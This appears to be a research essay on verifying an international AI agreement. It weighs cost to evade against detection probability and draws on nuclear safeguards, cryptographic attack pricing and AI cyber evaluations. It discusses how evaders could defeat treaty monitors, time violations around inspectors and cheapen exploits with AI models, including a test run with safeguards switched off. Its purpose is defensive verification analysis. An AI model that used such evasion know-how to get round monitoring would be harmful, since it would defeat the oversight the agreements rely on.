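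New experts also take time to train. Research companies told DeSombre Bernsen that even good graduates need a year or more before they can produce a usable exploit. Attacking an AI chip or a purpose-built monitor requires even rarer skills, and anyone who works on it is unavailable for ordinary espionage. A state that can run only a handful of OC5 operations has to choose among them. If evading an agreement takes three, the state may run short of suitable teams while it still has plenty of money.

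Large teams are also harder to keep secret. Suppose each member has an independent 0.1% chance a year of revealing the project, by defecting, boasting or making a mistake. With 100 people working for one year, as in an OC4 operation, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 10%. With 1,000 people working for three years, as in an OC5 operation, it is about 95%. The 0.1% is invented, and a government could lower it by keeping most of its staff ignorant of the purpose. Still, the calculation shows how a larger budget can stop reducing the detection probability, because beyond some point the extra people add as much risk as their work removes.

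Keeping staff ignorant can also hinder the evader's own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how a company could keep its research ideas from spies, and an evader running a secret AI project faces the same problem. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that each person knows only one part of the work. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated and shielded buildings, government vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to make research less productive. The experts they consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who give something away in casual conversation.

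A buyer can reveal its plan just by looking for an exploit. DeSombre Bernsen describes American buyers who won't tell sellers which product they want to attack, so companies sometimes develop exploits that nobody buys. Others have bought a company's entire catalogue to hide the one item they needed. Governments have many reasons to want an iPhone exploit, but a buyer looking for a way into a treaty monitor would have only one obvious reason. So a state would probably have to develop that exploit itself, with the few experts it has.

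A large computing project also leaves traces that a government can pay to move but not to eliminate. It needs chips from a small number of factories, megawatts of power, cooling and a building. The government can pay to hide the project better, but each purchase adds a supplier and a record.

### Iraq's hidden enrichment and Iran's breakout time

Iraq is one example of a state that spent heavily to hide a nuclear programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq secretly worked to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first bombs and then abandoned because it needed enormous amounts of equipment and electricity.

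The inefficiency was a kind of evasion penalty. Iraq accepted it partly because export controls did little to restrict the obsolete method, foreign analysts paid it little attention, and Iraqi industry could make much of the equipment. Later estimates put the cost of the whole nuclear programme at billions of dollars and its staff in the thousands. Foreign governments learned the scale of the enrichment work only after the war, from a defector and from inspectors with much greater powers.

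So Iraq, with a fraction of America's resources, paid for a huge, inefficient programme and escaped detection for most of a decade. The programme left many traces, but inspectors had no right to search undeclared buildings, and few people were looking for the technology it used. Despite the spending, Iraq was still far from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb when the war stopped the programme.

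The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a state's resources differently, by focusing on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and to cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium by about 98%.

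Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time from the number of centrifuges, their output and the stockpile, without knowing how much Iran valued a bomb. A larger budget would shorten it only if Iran could build and install more centrifuges, which takes time and which inspectors might notice. Negotiators could also compare breakout time directly with the time needed to respond. Under the agreement, a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last up to 24 days, which would take up a large part of a two-month breakout time but a small part of a one-year one.

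A similar figure can be calculated for AI. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. An evader with only the 2,096 hidden chips in Parshall's example would need at least 429 days, even if splitting the work between sites caused no delay. That figure is less stable than Iran's because physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium but not the work needed to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the 429 days would fall to about 215 within eight months, even with no new chips. The figure also covers only the chips that the verifier knows or suspects the evader has, and such an inventory can be badly wrong, as it was in Iraq.

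### Evaders who can wait

A researcher in compute verification objected in 2026 that a performance penalty deters only evaders with economic motives, because those preparing for catastrophic misuse "can pay and they can wait". The researcher suggested that perhaps only location checks, chip registries and remote off-switches would work against them.

The break-even formula supports the first half of the objection. If *S* is $100 billion and *V* is $10 trillion, evasion is profitable at any detection probability below 99%. Raising *C* by a few billion dollars or making a realistic improvement in detection would not deter such a state, so the verifier has to find the project early enough to stop it. Cost still matters under the suggested alternatives, though. A determined evader would also spend money to fake a chip's location or disable its off-switch, and the amount required limits which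 evaders can do it.

How much waiting hurts such an evader depends on when it waits, and waiting before it breaks the rules may even help. In Gan's model, a lagging country that complies for the first two years of a pause then needs less than half as long to catch up.

Running a prohibited workload slowly exposes it to detection for longer. If each day brings an independent 1% chance of detection, stretching a 90-day run to 360 days raises the chance of discovery from about 60% to about 97%. Slowing down reduces the evader's overall risk only if it cuts the daily chance of detection to less than about a quarter of what it was.

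## How quickly do cost estimates go out of date?

An attack may also get cheaper for an evader who can wait, because computing costs fall, tools improve, and researchers publish new methods. A cost estimate for a verification layer therefore needs a date and a rate at which to reduce it over time.

### The cheapest known attack

*GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) proposes a formal way to price attacks on cryptography. For each scheme, it lists the published attacks and the time, memory and quantum hardware each one uses, sets a price for each resource, and takes the cost of the cheapest attack. Suppose researchers know two ways to extract a chip's signing key, one for $100 million and one for $140 million. The known cost to break is then $100 million. If someone publishes a $30 million method, the known cost drops to $30 million, but a new $500 million method would not change it.

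Like a forgotten route added to an attack tree, a newly published attack can never raise the minimum cost, so the known cost is an upper bound on the true one. A lower bound is much harder to establish. Gupta and Rana note that for nearly every scheme in use, the best provable lower bound is only a small fraction of the claimed strength.

While the system and prices stay the same, the ceiling can only fall. A repair that blocks the cheapest attack raises it, and so does an increase in engineers' pay. Estimates also depend on which resources the analyst counts, so two analysts can publish very different costs for the same attack without either making a mistake. For example, ML-KEM-768, one version of a US standard for exchanging secret keys, is meant to be as strong as the cipher AES-192. If only computing time counts, it is 6 bits weaker, so breaking it takes 1/64 as much computing time.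 If memory counts as much as time, it is 126 bits stronger. Giving memory 4.5% of the weight of time is enough to reverse the ranking.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Gupta and Rana distinguish drift, the gradual improvement of known attacks, from jumps, when someone discovers a new kind of attack.

Gupta and Rana's example of drift comes from lattice cryptography, the family of schemes that includes ML-KEM. To break such a scheme, an attacker has to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. Between 2008 and 2016, better algorithms reduced the number of steps in this search, for a problem of ML-KEM-768's size, from about 2²⁶⁴ to 2¹⁸⁶. That is an average of 9.8 bits a year, or a factor of nearly 900 each year. Progress then stopped for nine years, and Gupta and Rana warn against extrapolating the earlier rate. The attack remained infeasible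 the whole time, so the decline made no practical difference.

To study jumps, they collected 22 cryptographic assumptions. By 2025 researchers had broken ten of them, at ages from 6 to 22 years. One of the ten, the basis of an encryption scheme called SIKE, was 11 years old when researchers found a method that broke the scheme in about an hour on a laptop.

Counting each of the 22 assumptions until it broke or until 2025 gives a total of about 440 years of exposure, with one break for every 44 years, or about 2.3% a year. This rate is crude because the list is short and hand-picked, and because breaks cluster when one technique works on several schemes. But using it is still better than projecting only drift, which assumes a rate of zero.

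### What AI has done to the price of finding flaws

AI models are quickly lowering the cost of finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report running an Anthropic model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen less serious problems. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

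Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into an exploit that takes full control of a machine, for less than $2,000 and in under a day. At the labour rate in Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study, its median exploit development time of 22 days would cost about $12,600. This suggests that the cost has fallen at least sixfold in nine years, though it compares one successful case with a median.

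The cost probably did not fall smoothly. In a test on a version of Firefox that lacked some of its protections, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned known crashes into working exploits in less than 1% of trials, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 72%. If the trials cost the same, the cost per exploit fell about 90-fold. Even if each trial with Mythos Preview cost five times as much, the cost per exploit would have fallen about 18-fold.

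Mythos Preview also failed against targets that resemble parts of a verification system. It found a flaw in a hypervisor but could not write a working exploit for it, and several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no exploit that worked remotely. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to do more to weaken defences that make an attack tedious than those that impose a hard barrier. If a monitor is difficult to attack mainly because its design is undocumented, the cost of breaking it could fall quickly.

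### What $168 paid for

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a more recent figure. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

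In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's test on a smaller, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same, which would cost roughly $2,000 at $805 a day.

The $168 is the cost of running the model under favourable conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An evader would have to gain that access and either defeat the safeguards or use a model without them, which a state might already have. It would also have to go months without setting off alarms. The figure leaves out the cost of all this and of developing the model. Because the target was a computer network, the result also provides little evidence about the cost of opening a chip.

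The result doesn't give a rate of decline either, because there is no earlier price to compare with $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so tests of it could at most put a lower bound on the cost of an attack.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two generations of models on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. If an attempt costs the same with either model, the cost per success fell by a factor of 4.5 on easy tasks and 2.3 on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite", so there is still no cost estimate for those attacks. A well-designed tamper-resistant monitor may belong in that category for now.

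### A new attack that changed no price

In November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography that an AI had discovered. The attack requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet, and works on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA (for digital signatures) use such lattices for efficiency.

The computation the new attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. Suppose one attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2 to the power of *n*/4 steps, and another takes 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 256, both take 2⁶⁴ steps. At *n* = 512, the first takes 2¹²⁸ steps but the second takes only 2⁸¹, so making the problem larger gives much less protection against the second attack.

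The real attack requires far more computation. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that it takes far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM takes about 2¹¹⁸ steps on an ordinary computer, by Gupta and Rana's figures. Adding the new attack to the list therefore doesn't change the minimum.

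NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in the standards but called for an urgent re-evaluation of projections. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. So the known cost has not changed, but it has become more likely to collapse, which an analyst who tracks only the cost of the best known attack would miss.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice attack. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the old cost estimates may have been too high from the start. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread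 threat".

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses but are not publishing their methods. This would be awkward for an agreement between the United States and China, because if the weaknesses affected a monitoring device, American officials could know that its cost to break had fallen while Chinese officials still relied on the old figure. Each party knows only the attacks that it has found, bought or read about, so the two could honestly calculate different costs for the same device.

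### When the cost goes up

Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because defenders can remove bugs before releasing new code, but warn of a difficult transition. When they wrote in April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. AISI also thinks AI can greatly improve defence.

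The top advertised price for an iPhone exploit rose about 28% a year between 2019 and 2024. Brokers offer these prices for exploits that work on current phones, which Apple keeps repairing and redesigning. The prices therefore do not show what it costs to break a phone that nobody has updated since 2019, or whether that cost has risen. The offers also predate Mythos Preview.

A treaty monitor could end up more like the phone without updates. Each side would want to inspect every change to the monitor's software in case the other had hidden a flaw in it, which could delay repairs by months. If the parties can't agree on any updates, the known cost of breaking the monitor can only fall, unless labour or equipment becomes more expensive for attackers.

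### Dating and discounting an estimate

The simplest way to allow for gradual decline is to choose a halving time, the number of years in which the cost falls by half. After *k* halvings, a cost of *C*₀ has fallen to *C*₀ / 2ᵏ. Suppose an analyst estimates in December 2026 that an attack costs $100 million, and expects the cost to halve every year. By December 2031, it would have halved five times, to $100 million / 32, or about $3 million.

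The result depends heavily on the halving time:

| Halving time | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $6.3 million | $98,000 | $95 |
| 1 year | $25 million | $3.1 million | $98,000 |
| 2 years | $50 million | $18 million | $3.1 million |
| 5 years | $76 million | $50 million | $25 million |

Nobody has measured how quickly the cost of attacking verification hardware halves. For software, a sixfold fall in cost since 2017 would mean a halving about every three and a half years, while the Firefox test implies a 90-fold fall between two models. An analyst has to choose a rate and say that it is a judgement.

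The $95 in the table is too low because it applies one rate of decline to the whole cost. AI may replace much of an engineer's work, but it does little to reduce the price of laboratory time, sample chips or a bribe. In the hypothetical $2.1 million project to extract a chip's key, about $1.26 million was for engineers. If the engineering cost halves every year, it falls to about $39,000 in five years, but the chips and laboratory still cost $800,000. Each attempt becomes about 59% cheaper, compared with 97% if the whole cost halved every year. Better tools could also raise the chance of success, which was one in four. If it rose to one in two, the cheaper attempts and better odds together would reduce the expected cost of a success from $8.2 million to about $1.7 million.

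An estimate should state the chance of a sudden collapse in cost separately, because averaging it into the $3 million figure would hide it. At 2.3% a year, the chance that someone finds a fundamentally new method within five years is about 11%. That rate comes from cryptographic assumptions, and the rate for chips may well be higher, given the three attestation attacks in 2025 alone. A more useful estimate would read: "$100 million in December 2026 by the cheapest known method, halving yearly, with a 2% chance each year of a collapse."

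### Hardware that stays installed for years

A verifier can also use the halving time to calculate how strong a device must be when inspectors install it. Suppose a monitor must cost at least $20 million to break throughout an eight-year service life. If the cost halves every year, it has to start at $20 million × 2⁸, or about $5.1 billion. With a two-year halving time, $320 million is enough. If the cost starts at $100 million and halves every year, it drops below $20 million after about 2.3 years, so the verifier should plan to replace or strengthen the monitor before then.

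If the parties in the Plan A scenario installed a device that cost $100 million to break when they reached their agreement in 2029, and never changed it, 11 yearly halvings would reduce that cost to about $49,000 by the end of the pause in 2040.

How long the protection must last depends on what it protects. An attack discovered in 2032 can't help an evader forge an attestation that the verifier checked and stored in 2030. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later, and the NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. If a monitoring system sends a developer's encrypted secrets, the encryption has to hold for as long as those secrets are valuable.

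Replacing cryptography is slow even when no treaty partner has to agree. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) describes NIST's plan for moving away from algorithms that a quantum computer could break. According to Matishak and Martin, a June 2026 executive order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. The NSA warns that buyers who leave out the new protections may later face "costly hardware replacement". After the recent discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Parties to an AI agreement would also need each other's consent, so they should decide in advance which discoveries require a replacement, who pays for it, and what extra inspections to hold in the meantime.

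CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a cryptographic scheme. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Gupta and Rana give an illustration in which one scheme has a 3% chance of being broken within five years and the other has a 5% chance. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both schemes are broken is 0.15%. A second scheme from the same family would add almost no protection. A hybrid signature would not stop an evader who extracts both keys from the chip.

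Regular retesting would show when to replace a device. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, so a verification agency could afford to test every new AI model against a copy of its monitoring software. It would also need human teams to attack the hardware, which would cost far more. If the agency kept the same target and recorded what each success cost, it would gradually replace its guess about the halving time with a measurement.

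## Is cost to evade a more robust measure than detection probability?

A robust measure remains useful even when the analyst is wrong about something. Five questions help compare cost to evade with detection probability. Can anyone observe the figure before inspectors install the layer? Does it depend on guessing what the evader will do? How badly does it fail if analysts have missed a cheap attack? How easily can an interested party slant it? Which decisions can it support?

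### What testers can observe before deployment

According to Julisch, any security metric must be valid (it tracks what it is meant to measure), accurate (it comes close to the true value), and precise (repeated measurements agree).

An agency can measure the cost to break a monitor before any treaty exists by paying teams to attack a copy. The result may not be very precise, since one team might succeed for $100,000 and another might spend $2 million and fail. The agency also needs to know the cost to evade rather than the cost to break the monitor. Nobody can calculate the cost to evade without a detection probability for each method, so anything that makes detection hard to observe also makes the cost to evade hard to observe.

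Researchers can estimate some detection probabilities before a treaty exists, even without real evaders to study. Sampling theory gives the probabilities for random visits, and Rahman and Tajdari measured them for workload monitoring by testing it against 20 families of disguise. Neither method shows whether a technician would talk or an inspector would take a bribe, and both cost to evade and detection probability depend on that. The advantage of cost to evade is therefore limited to devices that a team can attack in a laboratory, and to the cost of breaking those devices rather than evading them.

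### The evader chooses last

The best argument for cost comes from a dispute about terrorism. Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis for systems such as nuclear reactors, where they can estimate how often each part fails. The US Department of Homeland Security later applied it to terrorism, multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) objected that terrorism differs from hazards such as earthquakes because terrorists study the defence before choosing an attack.

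An attacker who reads a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult. The attacker chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

A forecast can mislead even if the attacker never sees it. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict plan B and recommend preparing only for that. But if the attacker can find out beforehand that B would fail, it will switch to A.

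The table gives the expected deaths that follow from these numbers. In the last row, an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Prepare only for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn can't tell which row applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which here means preparing for both plans.

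An evader of an AI agreement can do similar research by rehearsing on a replica of the monitoring equipment, and can also wait for a good moment to start. Suppose inspectors are nearby in half of all months, and a violation has a 40% chance of detection if it starts in one of those months and a 10% chance otherwise. An evader who starts in a random month faces a 25% chance of detection, while one who watches the inspectors and waits until they are away faces 10%.

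Cost to evade depends less on forecasts of evaders' behavior because it is the minimum cost over all known routes. An analyst who forecasts that evaders will attack the network taps may be wrong, and publishing the forecast may make it wrong. Cost to evade is calculated on the assumption that the evader will find and take the cheapest route, so publishing the figure doesn't make it wrong, although naming the route would save an evader the trouble of looking for it.

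However, this advantage comes from taking a minimum, not from measuring in dollars. The evasion curve gives the lowest detection probability an evader can achieve at each budget, so, like cost to evade, it doesn't require a forecast of the evader's choice. Brown and Cox's criticism applies to detection probabilities that average over evaders' expected choices.

It applies to historical averages as well. Brown and Cox give an invented record of past attacks, which shows how often each kind succeeded:

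| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A looks more dangerous in the last row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed. So even a long record of detected and undetected violations of an AI agreement could mislead a verifier who didn't know which evaders had attacked which layer.

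### The case for keeping probabilities

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who in 2010 had defended using probabilistic methods to assess terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argued that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", and that this applies to terrorists as much as to storms or machines. A probability of attack therefore describes the analyst's uncertainty, not a random process in the attacker's head. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of risk.

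In a later exchange, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox's toy examples did not show that their alternative would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

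Brown and Cox are right about the general claim, but Ezell has a point about practice. An agency with 100 inspectors has to decide where to send them, and any allocation implies a view of where violations are likely. Planning for the worst case still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which cases to include. If the agency includes an undetectable secret site that costs nothing, every allocation looks equally useless.

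Brown and Cox also recommend modelling the adversary's decisions in detail, but this has problems too. A US National Academies committee reviewed such work on nuclear proliferation in *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (National Research Council, 2013). It found no results backed by success in real-world applications and declined to endorse adding such work to existing assessments.

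Brown and Cox also cite research suggesting that expert forecasts of what nations and political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. If so, a verifier shouldn't put much trust in an estimate that a country has a 15% chance of cheating. But testers can measure the chance that a sensor notices a particular disguise. An agency can estimate that chance for each evasion route without forecasting which route a government will take, or whether it will cheat at all.

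### When analysts have missed a cheap attack

An estimate that evading attestation would cost $50 million depends on the belief that nobody knows a cheaper way. Readers can miss this weakness because the estimate looks like a price, whereas they can see that a 70% detection probability is somebody's belief.

Suppose analysts are 90% sure that the cheapest attack on a layer costs $50 million, and think there is a 10% chance that a $100,000 method exists. The average cost is then about $45 million. If the layer detects 90% of violations before someone breaks it and 5% afterwards, the average detection probability is 81.5% for an evader with $10 million, who could afford only the cheaper method. Both averages are only slightly lower than if analysts had ruled out that method, even though an evader who has it would pay $100,000 and face a 5% chance of detection.

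Both measures therefore fail when the missing attack defeats the whole layer. Random physical visits are less vulnerable to this because they don't rely on a single secret that one discovery can destroy, though they can still fail if someone leaks the schedule.

Estimates of the cost to evade can be very wrong because they multiply several uncertain numbers. If an attempt costs between $1 million and $4 million, and the chance of success is between 1 in 2 and 1 in 50, the expected cost of a success is between $2 million and $200 million. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for attacks on server attestation would cost about $170,000, but it turned out to cost less than $1,000.

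An estimated probability of 50% can be off by at most 50 percentage points, but how much an error matters depends on the decision it affects. A state can afford either $1,000 or $170,000, so correcting that cost estimate doesn't change which states could mount the attack. If the same state's break-even detection probability is 10%, reporting a true 5% as 15% makes the agency believe it has deterred the state when it hasn't.

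### Who gains from a misleading number?

A reported cost of breaking a monitoring device can be misleading even if it is true. A maker that wants to sell the device can inflate the figure by hiring weak testers or giving them little time. An opponent of the agreement can lower it by quoting only the price of the equipment, so that a year of skilled work by six people is reported as "a $1,000 attack".

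A single successful attack can refute an exaggerated cost to evade. If a maker claims that its device costs $10 million to break, a university team can disprove the claim by breaking it for $200,000. An exaggerated detection probability is harder to refute. If a maker claims 90% and its device detects seven violations in ten trials, the maker can reply that a device with a true rate of 90% would detect seven or fewer about 7% of the time. The agency would need more trials to settle the matter.

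An estimate of the cost to evade is harder to disprove when it is too low than when it is too high. Anyone can say that a clever team could defeat the device for $1,000, and no number of failed attempts will show that this is impossible. Using cost as the measure therefore gives better protection against makers who exaggerate a device's security than against opponents who understate it.

Detection probability is also easy to inflate, by choosing which attacks to test or by tolerating more false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm about every cluster detects every violation. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) describes a 1998 competition, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, whose organisers addressed this by plotting the share of attacks detected against the number of false alarms per day. They judged that a system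 with more than hundreds of false alarms a day was almost unusable, because analysts would spend hours dismissing them and stop believing real alarms.

Overall accuracy is no better as a safeguard. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a DARPA system for predicting international crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Simple models came close to those targets by mostly assuming each country would stay as it was, but they would miss every new conflict. Similarly, if violations occur in 1% of months, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

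### How often has anyone checked?

Neither measure has much of a track record. Verendel's 2009 survey, *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, classified research on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008, including methods borrowed from economics and reliability theory. Verendel concluded that the validity of most methods was unclear because researchers had rarely compared them with data from systems in operation. Many of the assumptions came from other fields, with little evidence that they held for security. Many verification calculations are simplified by assuming that the chances of detection on different days are independent, and there is little evidence for that assumption either.

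Iannacone and Bridges found similar problems a decade later. Their method converts the accuracy, speed and running costs of a defence into a single dollar figure. Like cost to evade, this figure makes very different tools comparable, though it measures the defender's cost rather than the attacker's. They say the difficulty of finding accurate inputs is a main drawback of their model and of all similar ones. The usual remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when each input changes, but they found that researchers rarely do one.

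Detection rates have this problem too, even when they come from experiments. The 1998 competition used a simulated network with hundreds of attacks of 32 types. Critics later found that traces of the simulation could have biased the results, and that a large share of the attacks were conspicuous but did little harm. In a related 1999 competition, entrants did badly on two types of attack. When other researchers mixed the training and test data and divided them again, the same methods did far better, because the attacks in the original test had been too different from those in the training data. That result supports Rahman and Tajdari's practice of testing their workload classifier on whole families of disguise left out of its training.

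### Which decisions can each measure support?

Cost is most useful for ruling out potential evaders. If an attack costs $200 million, give or take a factor of ten, a criminal group with $1 million cannot afford it even at the low estimate of $20 million. Cost also helps an agency decide what to repair first, because evaders can still use the cheapest route if the agency strengthens only the others.

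Even with accurate cost figures, an agency needs detection probabilities to decide how many inspectors to hire and how many layers to combine, and to judge whether a state that can pay for any known attack would still expect to lose by cheating.

| Test | Cost to evade | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Observable before deployment? | The cost to break a device is. The cost of concealment mostly isn't | Yes for random visits and known disguises. No for unknown exploits or people's loyalty |
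| Depends on guessing the evader's choices? | Only on the risk it will accept | Not if it is the lowest value at a stated budget. Yes if it is an average |
| If a cheap attack is unknown | Too high, possibly by a factor of hundreds | Too high for any evader who has the attack |
| Open to slanting? | One cheap success refutes an inflated figure. A figure that is too low is hard to refute | Easy to inflate with weak test attacks or more false alarms |
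| Decisions it supports | Which evaders can afford the attack, and what to repair first | Whether a state is deterred, and how many inspectors and layers to use |

Cost to evade is therefore not the more robust measure in general. It is better against poorly funded evaders and exaggerated claims. When the evader is a state, a detection probability at a stated budget is more useful, though harder to obtain. An agency that faces both kinds of evader needs both figures.

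### How nuclear analysts report both

Nuclear analysts have reported cost and detection probability together for two decades. The Generation IV International Forum is a group of countries that cooperate on new reactor designs. In 2002 it set up a working group to assess how well those designs would resist misuse by a state that wanted nuclear weapons. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) is the sixth version of the resulting method. It describes each route to a weapon with six measures:

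- **Technical difficulty** is the probability that the project fails for technical reasons, given the state's skills.
- **Proliferation cost** is the money and staff needed, expressed as a share of the state's annual military budget.
- **Proliferation time** runs from the first action on the route until the material is ready for use in a weapon.
- **Fissile material type** ranks the material by how much a weapons designer would want it.
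- **Detection probability** is the chance that safeguards reveal the activity.
- **Detection resource efficiency** is the amount of nuclear energy a plant can produce for each day of inspection it requires.

Analysts first choose a threat, such as secretly diverting material from a declared plant. They divide each route into segments and estimate the measures for each segment. They then add the costs and combine the detection probabilities using the same rule as for independent layers.

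Analysts assume throughout that the state has already decided to try to cheat, so they don't need to estimate how likely that is. This avoids the forecasts that Brown and Cox distrust most. Analysts set aside a route only if another is at least as good for the state on all six measures. They don't combine the measures into one score, because choosing weights would require assuming how much the state minds being caught.

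The Forum illustrates this with four unnamed routes. The table leaves out detection resource efficiency, which matters to inspectors rather than to the state. A low rating always means the route is easier or more attractive for the state.

| Route | Technical difficulty | Cost | Time | Material | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
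| 2 | Low | Very low | Low | Very low | Very low to low |
| 3 | Very low | Low | High to very high | Medium | Medium to high |
| 4 | Very low | Low | Low to medium | Medium to high | High to very high |

Route 2 takes longer than route 1 and is no better for the state in any other way, so analysts can set it aside. Analysts keep routes 3 and 4 because they are technically easier than route 1. The choice between 3 and 4 depends on whether the state would rather save time or avoid detection. Analysts don't have to assume that the state will take route 1, though most people would expect it to.

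The same expense matters less to a country with a large military budget. In the Forum's example scale, a route's cost is "very low" if it takes up to 5% of the country's annual military budget and "very high" if it takes more than the whole budget. A $1 billion project spread over five years costs $200 million a year, which is 10% of a $2 billion budget (low) but 1% of a $20 billion budget (very low).

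For a country that spends $300 billion a year on its military, anything up to $15 billion a year is "very low". The hidden 10-megawatt data centre, at $570 million over two years, would take about 0.1% of the budget. Nearly every cost estimate for evading an AI agreement would fall into the bottom category for such a country. The Forum notes that for some threats and routes, cost, time and technical difficulty may be weak barriers compared with detection, which then matters most.

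### A trial on an imaginary reactor site

The working group tried the method on a hypothetical nuclear site with four medium-sized fast reactors cooled by liquid sodium, dry fuel storage, and a plant for reprocessing spent fuel (Boyer, Erpenbeck and Scherer, 2012). According to *Implications for advanced safeguards derived from PR&PP case study results*, the exercise showed how safeguards would apply to a site that combines several stages of the fuel cycle.

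According to a presentation by the Generation IV International Forum (2011), the group carried out the study in 2007 and 2008 to demonstrate the method on an entire system, check that it worked at different levels of design detail, provide examples for future users, and find out what needed more development. The group did not aim to compare the estimates with real events, and could not have done so because the site was imaginary. The study could therefore show that analysts were able to fill in the six measures, but not that their estimates were right.

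After this and other applications, the group chose to improve the way analysts collect expert opinions and the scales for the measures. An AI verification agency would probably have trouble with both. The Forum describes the detection probability for a segment as "personal expert judgment" and says it should have a wide uncertainty range if nobody has designed the safeguards yet.

### What the reviewers thought of it

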